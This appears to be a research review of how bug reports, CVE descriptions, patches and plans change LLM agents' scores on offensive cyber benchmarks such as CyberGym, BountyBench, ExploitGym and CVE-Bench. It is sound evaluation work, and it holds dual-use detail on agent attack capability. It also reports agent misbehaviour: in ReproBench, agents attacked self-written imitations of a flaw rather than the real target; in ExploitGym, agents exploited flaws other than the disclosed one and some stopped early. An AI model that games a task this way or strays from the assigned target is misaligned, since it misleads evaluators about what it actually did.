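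This may explain why OpenAI's hints produced more progress than AgentCyberRange's map. OpenAI wrote its hints to identify the relevant parts of the network and their approximate order, which the map leaves out. The comparison is loose, though, because the models, networks and scoring all differ. OpenAI also warns that its milestones are only a rough measure, since it couldn't detect some important steps automatically and left them out. For example, ChatGPT agent found the web server's username more often than the other models, but OpenAI thinks it probably guessed the name.

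Solution code didn't guarantee success for older models. OpenAI found that these models sometimes didn't read the code properly in the Online Retailer scenario, although o1 and o3-mini succeeded with it on the smaller scenario. An agent may therefore fail to use information it has, particularly when the rest of the task is complicated.

By August 2025, OpenAI had expanded the range to five scenarios for its GPT-5 system card and dropped the solution-code condition "due to the ease of the task". It ran each scenario 30 times per condition. The table shows how many scenarios the models in each of the three cards solved at least once.

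| Model and date of card | Scenarios | Solved without help | Solved with hints | Solved with partial solution code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | 5 | 0 | 2 | Not run |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, August 2025 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Not run |

The smaller GPT-5 model was the first to solve Online Retailer, but it needed hints. The only scenario it solved without hints was Simple Privilege Escalation, where it succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts without them and consistently with them. OpenAI thinks the smaller model did better than the larger one because it typically worked longer on each attempt. If so, the larger model's low score is partly due to how long it kept trying rather than how well it could use the information.

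The number of attempts OpenAI allowed in its main measure varied with the help given. In the first two cards, agents got 12 attempts without help or with hints, but only one with the solution code. In the GPT-5 card, they got 12 without hints and one with them. Because the stricter limit applied to agents with more help, the published scores understate how much the help improved performance. The number of runs also matters when success is rare. ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at Simple Privilege Escalation in July, then solved it once in 30 attempts for the August card.

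Later system cards put more weight on what agents achieve without hints. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 passed six of nine scenarios. It counted a scenario as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeded, and reported no separate condition with hints. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) applies the same pass rule to 15 scenarios, of which GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. Both models passed Online Retailer, which no model had solved in April 2025 even with a plan. OpenAI had made the test harder by adding scenarios, and models no longer needed hints to score above zero.

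OpenAI reported one case with a more targeted hint, in a scenario called Binary Exploitation. The agent has to notice that an internal server runs a modified program, find a copy of it, work out how it functions and attack the server. Earlier models solved this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses that the exploit needed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved it without them. The addresses help with one narrow part of the work, so the comparison shows more precisely where the earlier models got stuck than a general plan could.

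The scenarios may still make the right path too easy to find. OpenAI acknowledges that they contain fewer distractions than a network people have used for years, and that they don't represent well-defended targets. A hint about which machines matter would probably help more in a network with many distractions, but OpenAI hasn't published results that test this.

### Starting information in The Last Ones

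The UK AI Security Institute's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a corporate network. Folkerts and colleagues at the institute presented results from it in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (March 2026). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from that work, describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps in nine milestones. The agent's goal is to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database, which requires it to scout the network, use stolen credentials, move between hosts and analyse unfamiliar software.

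That description covers the agent's tools, which include a standard set of attack software and some specialised additions, and its budget of up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). It doesn't give the opening prompt, specify whether the agent receives a network map, or mention any comparison between disclosure levels. The reused data come from five independent runs per test and are used to measure how progress changes with the amount of computation.

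The milestones can show how far an agent got, but not whether it stopped because it didn't find a pivot host or because it couldn't break into one. Giving the agent the pivot host's address in a second set of runs would distinguish between these causes.

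## How much do a bug report, a crash trace or a patch help when the agent has the source code?

An agent with a program's source code can look for a flaw by reading the code instead of probing a running system. But the code may be hundreds of thousands of lines long, so a bug report, a crash trace or a patch can still save the agent a lot of searching. In CyberGym, a benchmark that adds these three in turn, each addition raised a 2025 agent's score, but the agent still failed more than 80% of the tasks when given all three.

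### Four amounts of information about the same flaw

Wang, Shi and colleagues at UC Berkeley introduced CyberGym in 2025, and Liu and colleagues later modelled AgentCyberRange's disclosure levels on it. CyberGym contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects written mainly in C and C++. The vulnerabilities are memory errors, such as reading past the end of a block of data. Google's OSS-Fuzz service found them by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many random inputs and watching for crashes.

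The agent has to write a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw but doesn't have to exploit it. The verifier runs this input on two builds of the program, one from before the patch and one from after. Both builds contain sanitizers, checks that stop the program with an error report when it misuses memory. The agent succeeds if its input crashes the vulnerable build but not the patched one. During the run, it can try inputs on the vulnerable build and read the output.

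At the lowest disclosure level, the agent receives only the vulnerable source code and can look for any flaw. The median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines.

The next level adds a description with a median length of 24 words. Wang, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite it from the note the developers attached to their patch, and removed tasks whose notes were too vague. A typical description therefore gives the flaw's approximate location, type and cause. In one published run, the description named the vulnerable function and its missing length check. The agent searched the code for those names, found a sample file in the right format and triggered the crash on its second attempt.

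The next level adds the crash trace from a known triggering input, with function names, files and line numbers. The highest level adds the full patched source code and the patch itself, which typically changes seven lines in one file. An agent could in principle compile the patched code and check the verifier's second condition itself, so this level may give it better feedback as well as more information about the flaw.

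### Scores at each level

Wang, Shi and colleagues compared the levels with one agent, GPT-4.1 in OpenHands, a general-purpose coding scaffold. In their main experiments, they limited OpenHands to 100 steps per task.

| What the agent received | Success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable source code | 3.5% | |
| Description added | 9.4% | +5.9 points |
| Crash trace also added | 13.1% | +3.7 points |
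| Patch and patched code also added | 17.1% | +4.0 points |

The description helped most, both in percentage points and in proportion, multiplying the score by about 2.7. The crash trace and the patch each raised it by roughly another third. These rates correspond to about 53, 142, 197 and 258 solved tasks out of the full set of 1,507, so the increases are too large to be chance. However, the description combines the bug's location, type and cause, so the results don't show which of these the agent needed.

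Even with the patch, which shows the lines the developers changed, the agent failed 83% of the time, so finding the flaw was clearly not the only obstacle. The agent probably struggled because it also has to build an input that gets through the rest of the program and reaches those lines in the right state. With the description, GPT-4.1 solved 43.5% of tasks for which the known triggering input was shorter than 10 bytes. Its success rate fell to 11.1% for inputs of 10 to 99 bytes and to about 6% for most longer ones. Longer inputs usually mean a more complicated file format, which a patch doesn't explain.

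Changing the agent affected scores as much as adding information did. Wang, Shi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four different scaffolds with only the code and the description. Each scaffold solved at most 9.4% of tasks, but the tasks that at least one of them solved made up 18.4% of the total, slightly more than OpenHands solved alone with the crash trace and the patch. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort, with the information unchanged, increased its score from 7.7% to 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks.

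The description also tells the agent which flaw counts, much as the endpoint list did in AgentCyberRange. An agent with only the code gets no credit for finding a flaw that is also in the patched build. In the experiments, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed patched builds, and some of these exposed unreported flaws. Wang, Shi and colleagues then gave agents only the code of the latest versions of 431 projects and counted any new flaw. They confirmed 7 previously unknown vulnerabilities found with GPT-4.1 and 22 found with GPT-5. Both counts are small for so many projects, but a model that scored 3.5% could still make real discoveries.

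Memory of public bug reports doesn't seem to explain the agent's 3.5% success rate with only the code. It solved the same share, five of 142, of the flaws disclosed after GPT-4.1's training data ended. When it also had the description, it solved eight. That is a smaller improvement than on the whole set, but there are too few successes for the difference to mean much.

### Does the order of the hints matter?

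CyberGym always adds information in the same order, so its results show how much a patch helps an agent that already has a description and a crash trace, but not how much it would help without them. If two hints reveal the same function, most of the improvement in score comes when the first one is added.

*CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work from patches to compiled programs, tested whether adding a description helps an agent that already has the patch. On the easier of its two success measures, Codex succeeded in 45 of 50 tasks without a description and 43 with one, while Kimi succeeded in 32 without one and 35 with one. Differences this small could easily be chance. The description may have added little because the patch already showed where to look, though Codex also had little room to improve.

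A hint can save time and money even when it hardly affects the score. On one task, Kimi ran for 10.7 hours without the description, cost $56.30 and produced no valid proof of concept. With the description, which pointed to the right part of a decompression library, it ran for 2.6 hours and cost $9.39. One task isn't enough to establish the typical saving, but it shows why evaluators should record time and cost as well as success at each level.

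Researchers also disagree about which of CyberGym's levels resembles real work. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) treats the code and description as the most realistic combination, because a developer who receives a bug report has exactly these, and argues that the crash trace and patch leak parts of the solution. Wang, Shi and colleagues see the patch as realistic too, since attackers study released patches to attack systems that haven't installed them. Both views are reasonable, because the first describes a developer and the second describes an attacker, who may have the patch even though it gives away part of the answer.

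### What has changed since the 2025 comparison

The increases in the table were measured with GPT-4.1, and their sizes can't be assumed to hold for current agents. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code on all 1,507 tasks with the code and description. It had one attempt of up to four hours per task, without web access, and passed 85.3%. A crash trace and a patch could therefore add at most 14.7 percentage points. For an agent this strong, comparing the code alone with the code plus a description would be more informative, but Ding and Wu didn't run GLM-5.3 without the description.

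They did check whether the hints are correct. For each task, they took the flaw that caused the known crash as the intended target and compared it with the description, the patch and the two builds. They labelled 338 tasks (22.4%) as inconsistent. In 205 of these, the patched build still contains a flaw that fits the description, so an agent can do what the description asks and still fail because its input crashes both builds. In another 110, the description and the patch point to a flaw other than the one that caused the crash.

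These 110 tasks make the levels harder to compare. An agent that has only the description may look for the wrong flaw, while one that also has the crash trace can notice that the two conflict. So some of the 3.7 points GPT-4.1 gained from the trace may come from correcting bad descriptions rather than adding detail to good ones. GLM-5.3 passed 63.6% of the 110 tasks and 90.0% of the tasks in which Ding and Wu found no inconsistency, but they caution that the two groups may also differ in difficulty.

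The labels are uncertain. A language model assessed every task twice, and experts settled the 107 cases where the assessments disagreed. When reviewers checked 90 of the remaining tasks without seeing the labels, they changed two labels. That suggests the labels are mostly right, but the sample was small, and this kind of review can miss mistakes that the model and the reviewers share.

### BountyBench: from no information to the full report

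CyberGym's targets are programs that process an input, while *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also includes whole applications with servers and databases. It uses 40 bug reports on 25 open-source systems, all of which earned rewards from the organisations concerned. The agent has the source code, access to any running servers and, where needed, user accounts.

A flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, illustrates the four disclosure levels. The flaw lets a user delete another organisation's project because the software doesn't check who owns the project.

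| Information disclosed | What the agent learns about Lunary |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing about the flaw |
| Weakness class | It is a way around authorisation using a value that the user controls |
| Class and report title | It lets someone delete any organisation's project |
| Full report | The affected code and the steps to reproduce the flaw |

Without information about the flaw, the agent has a detection task, in which it must find a flaw and write an exploit for it. The agent succeeds if the exploit works on the current version of the system but fails on at least one patched version, or if the exploit violates a condition that should always hold, such as the server staying available. With the full report, the goal is narrower because the agent must exploit the reported flaw in a specified way. It also receives the verifier's requirements and any details the exploit needs, such as the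 identifier of the project to delete.

The next table gives the success rates at the two ends of this range. Each agent had up to three attempts per task. Five agents used a scaffold adapted from Cybench with a limit of 50 model calls, while Claude Code and Codex had no such limit.

| Agent | No information | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% |
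| Codex with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% |
| Custom scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% |
| Custom scaffold with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Custom scaffold with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% |
| Custom scaffold with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% |
| Custom scaffold with o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% |
| Mean | 4.1% | 46.9% |

The mean rose more than elevenfold, a much larger increase than in CyberGym. The hints probably explain much of the difference, because a full BountyBench report includes the steps to reproduce the flaw, while even CyberGym's highest level leaves the agent to construct the triggering input. The change of goal also contributes to the 43-point increase, so information doesn't account for all of it.

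The agents' ranking also depended on how much information they received. Codex with o3 was the best agent without information but only fourth with the full report, and GPT-4.1 went from no successes to third place. The ranking without information could easily have been different, however, because the leading agent solved five of the 40 tasks and the next three solved two each.

Zhang and colleagues measure the effect of the weakness class alone by the rewards attached to the flaws that agents found. The total for all eight agents rose from $9,700 without information to $18,705 with the class. It rose for six agents and fell for two. The comparison is rough because rewards range from $40 to $30,485, so one extra success can change the total a lot. Still, it suggests that knowing the class can help an agent that doesn't know the flaw's location. In AgentCyberRange's web tests, where agents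 already had the vulnerable endpoints, the class added little.

The weakness class also differs from a report's title and reproduction steps in that an attacker could find it by trial and error. The standard list has fewer than 1,000 classes, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, someone could run an agent repeatedly and suggest a different class each time. Their runs with the class cost about $3.30 per agent and task, including repeat attempts. Trying every class would therefore cost up to about $3,300 per task at 2025 prices, although trying only the most common ones would be much cheaper.

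### Will tests with little information stay useful for longer?

Zhang and colleagues argue that offering several levels of information will keep the benchmark useful for longer. In their results, many agents tied when given no information or only the weakness class, and the differences became clearer when agents were given more. They expect that, as agents improve, scores with the full report will approach the maximum and stop distinguishing between strong agents. By then, agents should succeed often enough with little information for scores at those levels to show the differences.

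Later results elsewhere fit this prediction. GLM-5.3 scored 85.3% on CyberGym when given the description, which leaves little room to distinguish better agents. When given only the code, GPT-5 found about three times as many new vulnerabilities as GPT-4.1. But the argument depends on two conditions that may not hold.

Newer models may have read BountyBench's bug reports in training and so already know the flaws, since the reports are public and organisations disclosed 85% of them in 2024 or 2025. This was less of a problem in the original tests, because $7,920 of the $9,700 in rewards came from flaws disclosed after the training cutoff of the model that found them.

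The other is that the verifier can detect what a better agent finds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that BountyBench is limited to the vulnerabilities they have added to each system, so an agent that finds any other flaw scores zero unless its exploit also breaks one of the general checks. The benchmark also has only 40 tasks, so each success is worth 2.5 percentage points, and two good agents could tie by chance or appear different when they aren't.

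### ExploitGym and the flaw the agent was given

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a working proof of concept, which is what CyberGym asks it to produce. The agent then has to capture a flag that it can reach only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. The benchmark contains 898 vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, many taken from CyberGym; 185 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome; and 193 in the Linux kernel.

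In ExploitGym, evaluators can include or withhold the triggering input, the description and the patch independently. This is better for measuring hints than adding them in a fixed sequence, because it lets evaluators test each one alone and in combination. By default, the agent receives the input and the description but not the patch. The May 2026 paper and its appendices report no runs with the input or the description withheld, and none with the patch added, so they don't show how much each hint helps with exploitation.

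These results show how much work remains after the agent has a proof of concept. With standard defences off and a limit of two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview had 157 successes, the most of any model, and GLM-5.1 had only four. A later version, GLM-5.3, produced a valid proof of concept for most of CyberGym's tasks, but the comparison is loose because the versions and time limits differ.

To succeed in ExploitGym, an agent must capture the flag by exploiting the flaw that the evaluators disclosed. Another agent reads the full record of the run to judge whether it did. The table shows how often the exploits used the disclosed flaw.

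| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the intended flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 66.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 77.8% |

(Wang, Schiller and colleagues print 56.7% for GPT-5.5, but 120 of 210 is 57.1%.)

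GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags through a flaw other than the one it was given, and Claude Mythos Preview captured 69 this way. The researchers read the records and found that the agent had usually noticed a more powerful flaw nearby while studying the disclosed one, for example in neighbouring code with weaker checks, and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the disclosed flaw was unusable and searched the source code for another, in a few cases with its own fuzzing.

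The judges seem reliable enough for these numbers to be broadly right. On 58 runs labelled by human experts, a judge based on GPT-5.5 matched every label, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56. In both of its mistakes, the Claude judge counted an exploit of an unrelated flaw as an exploit of the intended one. It was the only judge used for the runs by Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, so the true gap for those two models may be slightly larger than the table shows.

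Two other agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often stopped early after judging the disclosed flaw unexploitable. Claude Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes per task and exploited seven intended flaws, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 spent 67 minutes and exploited 15. Some of the judgements may have been correct, since not every ExploitGym task has a known exploit. But in at least some runs, a more persistent agent also judged the flaw unexploitable, kept looking and captured the flag another way.

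### What a score tied to one flaw measures

Intended successes are the right measure for a company that has just received a bug report and wants to know whether an attacker could exploit that particular flaw. Flags are a closer measure of the danger from an attacker who wants to get into the program and doesn't care which flaw provides the way in. Counting flags instead of intended successes raises GPT-5.5's score from 13.4% of the tasks to 23.4% and narrows the gap between it and Claude Mythos Preview from 37 tasks to 16.

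Wang, Schiller and colleagues see the unintended exploits as an important sign of capability but use the stricter count as their main measure. They note that real software often has several flaws, some easier to exploit than the intended one, and that agents may already know about flaws in older versions. The flag count could therefore overstate how well an agent would do against up-to-date software. The stricter count also makes agents easier to compare, because each has to solve the same problem.

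CyberGym has a milder form of the same difficulty, even though its verifier tests every input on a patched build. The patched build can contain more than one fix, so an input that triggers an unrelated flaw may pass. Ding and Wu judged that 89 of GLM-5.3's 1,286 passes (6.9%) triggered a different flaw from the intended one, and found insufficient evidence to judge another ten. Counting only the passes confirmed to trigger the intended flaw lowers the model's score from 85.3% to 78.8%. The verifier had already rejected another 124 inputs that triggered the wrong flaw and crashed both builds, as well as 20 that triggered the intended flaw on the vulnerable build. These figures come from one run, and no independent reviewers have validated the judgements about which flaw each input triggered.

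Counting only intended successes could distort comparisons between disclosure levels. If evaluators ran ExploitGym again without the description and the triggering input, an agent would no longer know which flaw counted, so it would probably use whichever one it found first. Its score for intended successes could fall sharply even if it captured just as many flags, and the drop would look like a loss of ability. If evaluators recorded both intended successes and captured flags at each level, they could tell whether the extra information had helped the agent break into the program or had only identified which flaw would earn credit.

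## What changes when the agent is given the public description of a known vulnerability?

The one-day setting represents an attacker who gives an agent a published CVE description and has the agent attack unpatched systems. In April 2024, researchers reported that the description raised an agent's success rate from 7% to 87%. Later comparisons found smaller gains, and one agent did better without the description.

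### From 7% to 87%

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 flaws in open-source software. Fourteen came from the CVE database and covered web applications, Python packages and a container tool. The other came from an academic paper on database attacks. Their agent was a simple 91-line program that ran GPT-4 in a loop with a browser, a terminal, a code interpreter and web search.

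With the description, the GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts and succeeded in 40% of individual attempts. Without it, the agent exploited one of the 15 (7%) in five attempts at each. The nine other models in the study exploited none of the flaws even with the description. GPT-4 missed one flaw because it couldn't navigate the website. The other may have confused it because the detailed description was in Chinese while the prompt was in English.

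Fang and colleagues concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. Without a description, it typically chose one type of attack, such as SQL injection, and tried variations of it without going back to test other types. It averaged 21 actions, compared with 24 when given the description, even though it also had to find the vulnerability. The researchers suspected this was partly because the model could consider only a limited amount of text at once, and suggested adding a planner and helper agents.

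The description may help the agent with the attack as well as the search, for example by naming the unsafe input. In the same study, the agent without the description correctly identified five of the 15 flaws but exploited only one of them. With the description, it failed on only two of the 15, so it could exploit at least two of the four that it had identified but not exploited. Luck may also explain some of this difference, because an agent that identifies a flaw in only one of five attempts gets only one chance to exploit it.

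### A team that searches for the missing information

Two months later, the same group published *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). They withheld the description and replaced the single agent with a team. A planner explores the website and decides which pages to attack and which types of flaw to try. A manager assigns the work to specialists and passes on findings from earlier runs.

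Four of the six specialists each handle one type of web flaw, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting. The fifth runs a vulnerability scanner, and the sixth is a generalist. Each specialist has five or six documents that the researchers collected from the web.

A CVE description usually gives the type of flaw and often its approximate location. Without it, the team of agents finds both by trial and error. There are only a few common types of web flaw, so the manager can try a specialist for each one. If one specialist fails, another takes over with a different approach, so the first doesn't have to change its own.

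In one run on a content management system with two listed flaws, the cross-site scripting specialist gave up early in its first attempt, and exploited an unlisted flaw in its second and a listed one in its third. The SQL injection specialist then failed three times, but its attempts drew attention to the administration page. The team sent another specialist there, and it exploited the other listed flaw on its first attempt.

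In the original version of the paper, a team of agents without the description exploited 53% of the 15 flaws in at least one of five attempts. This was 2.7 times the rate of a single agent without the description, which implies a rate of about 20% for that agent. A single agent with the description did about 1.4 times as well as the team, which implies about 74%. The team's search therefore closed more than half of the gap between a single agent without the description and one with it. A later revision uses 14 flaws and lowers the team's rate to 42%, so the exact share is uncertain.

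The team's specialists also had documents that the target's website didn't provide. Removing these documents cut the success rate per attempt to about a quarter of its previous level, as did replacing the specialists with a single general agent. The researchers describe the documents only as relevant to "the specific vulnerability at hand", which could mean a type of flaw or one of the tested flaws. If some documents covered the tested flaws, the team had part of the missing description.

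The team never found the flaw in the ticket reservation system alf.io, which is at an endpoint that isn't mentioned anywhere on the website. The single agent in the April study had exploited this flaw with the description. Searching also cost more. Fang and colleagues estimate $24.40 per successful exploit for the team, 2.8 times the $8.80 they had calculated for the single agent with the description, although the two sets of flaws differ.

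### Two prompts for 40 web vulnerabilities

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger comparison, using 40 critical web vulnerabilities from May and June 2024. In the zero-day setting, the agent is told to find and exploit vulnerabilities in a website until it achieves one of eight outcomes, such as reading a secret database table, logging in as the administrator or making the website stop responding. In the one-day setting, the prompt opens with the CVE description, and the agent is told to exploit that vulnerability to achieve one of the same outcomes.

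The prompts differ in the goal as well as the information, since an agent without the description may use any flaw. The verifier checks only for the eight outcomes, so it doesn't test whether an agent in the one-day setting used the described flaw.

The descriptions also vary in detail. One for the data viewer D-Tale identifies the programming mistake and the vulnerable endpoint, while one for a WordPress plugin mentions only that several functions lack a permission check. Agents in the "one-day" setting therefore receive less uniform information than agents given AgentCyberRange's list of endpoints, which always includes the address.

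The researchers ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds: the Cybench agent, the general-purpose agent AutoGPT, and the team of specialists from the earlier study. They gave the team the extra tool sqlmap, which automatically finds and exploits SQL injection vulnerabilities. Each agent had 30 steps per attempt and made five attempts at every task.

The best success rate was 13% (about five of the 40 vulnerabilities) in the zero-day setting and 25% (about ten) in the one-day setting. (The paper's introduction gives 13% as the one-day rate, but its results and conclusion give it as the zero-day rate.) The two rates may belong to different agents, so they don't show that the description doubled any one agent's score.

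The difference is far smaller than the 80 points in the April 2024 study. Zhu and colleagues observe that CVE descriptions are often brief, so an agent still has to try several approaches to understand the flaw. The studies also used different vulnerabilities, models and definitions of success, any of which could have contributed.

The team's results show again that a tool can replace a hint, since sqlmap can find injection flaws without a description. When the team had no descriptions, 68% of its successful attacks involved reading the database, which sqlmap can do once it finds such a flaw. With descriptions, the share fell to 30%, as they led the team to a wider range of attacks.

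### Easier flaws and higher costs

AutoGPT exploited more targets without the description than with it. The researchers found from its logs that it had sometimes discovered an easier flaw to exploit than the one in the CVE. In a payroll system, for example, the CVE describes an SQL injection flaw on an inner page, but AutoGPT found another in the login form. An agent that follows the description may spend its 30 steps on the harder flaw.

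The paper cites this example as a zero-day success, but its detailed account labels the run as one-day. If the one-day label is correct, the agent had the description and still attacked a flaw other than the one described. In either case, an easier flaw was available, and the verifier accepted an attack on it.

Surprisingly, runs with the description cost slightly more for two of the three agents. The table shows the averages per task.

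| Agent | Cost, zero-day | Cost, one-day | Time, zero-day | Time, one-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench agent | $0.60 | $0.70 | 876 seconds | 602 seconds |
| Team of specialists | $1.70 | $1.70 | 1,144 seconds | 1,301 seconds |
| AutoGPT | $0.80 | $1.00 | 3,642 seconds | 264 seconds |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent with a promising lead takes more steps to pursue it. This may be true, but the differences in cost are small, and two of the agents finished sooner with the description. AutoGPT took four minutes instead of an hour. The costs are averages over all tasks, including failures, so an agent whose success rate rose enough would still have cost less per successful exploit.

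### What the description leaves out

A CVE description may say that only logged-in users can reach a flaw, but it doesn't give the agent a login. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, tested how much this matters as part of a study of 80 web vulnerabilities. They combined three scaffolds (OpenHands, SWE-agent and CAI) with three models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1).

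In the full task, an agent received the source code and the CVE description. It had to get the application running, locate the flaw and write a working proof of concept. The best combination, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 22.5% of the vulnerabilities in at least one of three attempts and on 10.0% in a single attempt.

The researchers also tested the last stage separately, after supplying the results of the earlier stages, including the exact file and line of the flaw. With this help, the same combination triggered 21.3% of the vulnerabilities. About 70% of its scripts ran without errors, but most of those didn't trigger the flaw. One obstacle was that many applications require a login, and the researchers had barred the agents from using a browser.

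For 12 SQL injection flaws, they then varied only the help with logging in.

| Help with logging in | OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | Mean of all nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| A working login token | 67% | 50% |
| A prompt to log in by itself | 50% | 28% |
| None | 8% | 3% |

The means, calculated from the nine individual results, imply a relative loss of about 44% when the agent had to log in by itself. Liu, Zhao and colleagues state 33.3% in their text.

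Twelve flaws is a small sample, but all nine combinations did worse each time they got less help. The effect is also large compared with the main experiment, in which OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 triggered no SQL injection flaws at all, even when given the exact location. A missing login can make an agent look unable to exploit a flaw it can exploit once it has access. The ban on browsers probably exaggerated the effect, since an agent with a browser could have filled in the login form.

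### Only a CVE number

*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents even less information about each flaw. The agents received a CVE number and had to find everything else online, including a copy of the vulnerable software. The 30 vulnerabilities are in firmware, the built-in software of devices such as routers and cameras. To succeed, an agent had to get the right firmware running outside the device and trigger the flaw. Five models made three attempts at each vulnerability, for 450 runs.

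The agents easily recovered the information that a CVE description would have given them. Counting each model's best attempt per vulnerability, they averaged 13.9 of 15 points for gathering this information but only 3.7 of 20 for getting the vulnerable service to run. Only eight of the 150 combinations of model and vulnerability (5.3%) ended in a real reproduction, five of them by GLM-5.2.

In 45.3% of the runs, the agent wrote a program that imitated the flaw and attacked that instead of the firmware. In 14 of 15 runs on one Xiaomi vulnerability, the agent assumed that the firmware was unavailable. In the other run, it checked Xiaomi's download server and found the firmware there. The scoring rules gave no credit for attacking an imitation, but a verifier that checked only for a crash or a convincing report might have accepted many of these runs.

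He and colleagues did not test agents that were given a CVE description, so the low success rate is little evidence of how much a description helps. Giving an agent with web access the CVE number may disclose nearly as much as giving it the description. The larger difference from CVE-Bench is that nobody prepared a working target. Technical problems may also have lowered the score, since 81 of the 450 runs failed because of provider errors, timeouts and similar faults, and left no record of the agent's work.

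### Memory of published exploits

Advisories, blog posts and published exploits often give a vulnerability's CVE number along with the name and version of the product. A model trained on these texts may recall the exploit when a prompt includes the number or the product's name, even though the number itself contains no technical information about the flaw. The gain from a description can therefore come from both the facts in the prompt and what the model learned in training.

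Even without a description, an agent may recognise the application and recall its known flaws, which can also raise its score. This would narrow the gap between scores with and without the description.

The study of agent teams has the strongest control for memory. All of its vulnerabilities appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, and the researchers checked that the team didn't search for them online. It isn't clear whether that check also covered the single agent. Giving the single agent the description raised its success rate from about 20% to about 74%, a gain that memory from training can't explain because the vulnerabilities were too recent.

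The April 2024 study only partly controls for memory. Eleven of its 15 vulnerabilities appeared after the training data ended. Given the descriptions, the agent exploited all four older vulnerabilities and nine of the 11 newer ones (82%), so it could succeed without having seen the vulnerability in training. However, it could also search the web, and Fang and colleagues don't report whether it found published exploits that way.

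The other three studies report no control:

- Zhu and colleagues don't compare vulnerabilities from before and after the end of GPT-4o's training data. Their benchmark's data and code are also public, so newer models may have read them, which makes the much higher CVE-Bench scores that developers have since reported harder to interpret.
- Liu, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that many of their vulnerabilities became public before the models' training data ended, and that memory may have inflated the scores.
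- He and colleagues let agents search the web, so their results can't separate what a model remembered from what it looked up. Memory alone wouldn't earn full marks, however, because the agent had to trigger the flaw in real firmware.

An exploit that a model remembers is as dangerous to an unpatched system as one it works out for itself. But a model can't remember an exploit for a vulnerability that became public after its training, and the number of unpatched systems an attacker can find is likely to be highest soon after publication. A score that depends on memory would overstate the danger in those first days.

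Evaluators could measure the effect of memory by giving an agent only the CVE number and no web access. Any improvement over the zero-day setting would have to come from training, because the number doesn't describe the flaw. Evaluators could also disguise the product's name in the description and the target, which would keep the technical facts but make the published exploit harder to recall. None of these five studies tried either test.

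## Why do some hints change nothing, or even lower the score?

An accurate hint may not help an agent that already has the information or is stuck on something else. A score can also fall by chance after a hint. *VAST* (Wan, 2026), a single-author preprint from the company Scantist, provides the cleanest comparison of useful and useless hints. Three models attempted the same constructed tasks with three different prompts. General advice made almost no difference, while a detailed guide raised the success rate from 13% to 84%. In AgentCyberRange, some scores fell when agents received more information, but most of these drops are too small to distinguish from chance.

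### Three prompts for the same 30 tasks

Wan's 30 tasks use ten small web services that imitate business applications, each in three versions. The agent receives a service's address and an ordinary user's login. After the agent logs in, the service returns a catalogue of its addresses, records and field names. The flaw is often easy to exploit, but the agent must complete a workflow first. In the easiest version, it must create a record whose values fit those of the target record. The middle version also requires it to open, amend and finalise a draft, and in the hardest version any mistake cancels the draft.

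The three prompts share the same basic instructions. One adds nothing, so the agent has only the catalogue. Another adds general advice on where the catalogue describes the workflow, what kinds of conditions the agent may have to meet and how to respond to an error message. Instead of this advice, the last adds a guide to the workflow, with the rules for naming fields, the values for each record and the order of the steps.

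Each model attempted each task once with each prompt, for 270 runs. Every run had a limit of 40 model responses and no limit on requests to the service. The table shows how many of the 30 tasks each model solved.

| Model | Catalogue only | With general advice | With full guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 5 | 6 | 28 |
| Grok-4.7 | 5 | 5 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | 3 | 25 |
| Total (of 90) | 12 | 14 | 76 |

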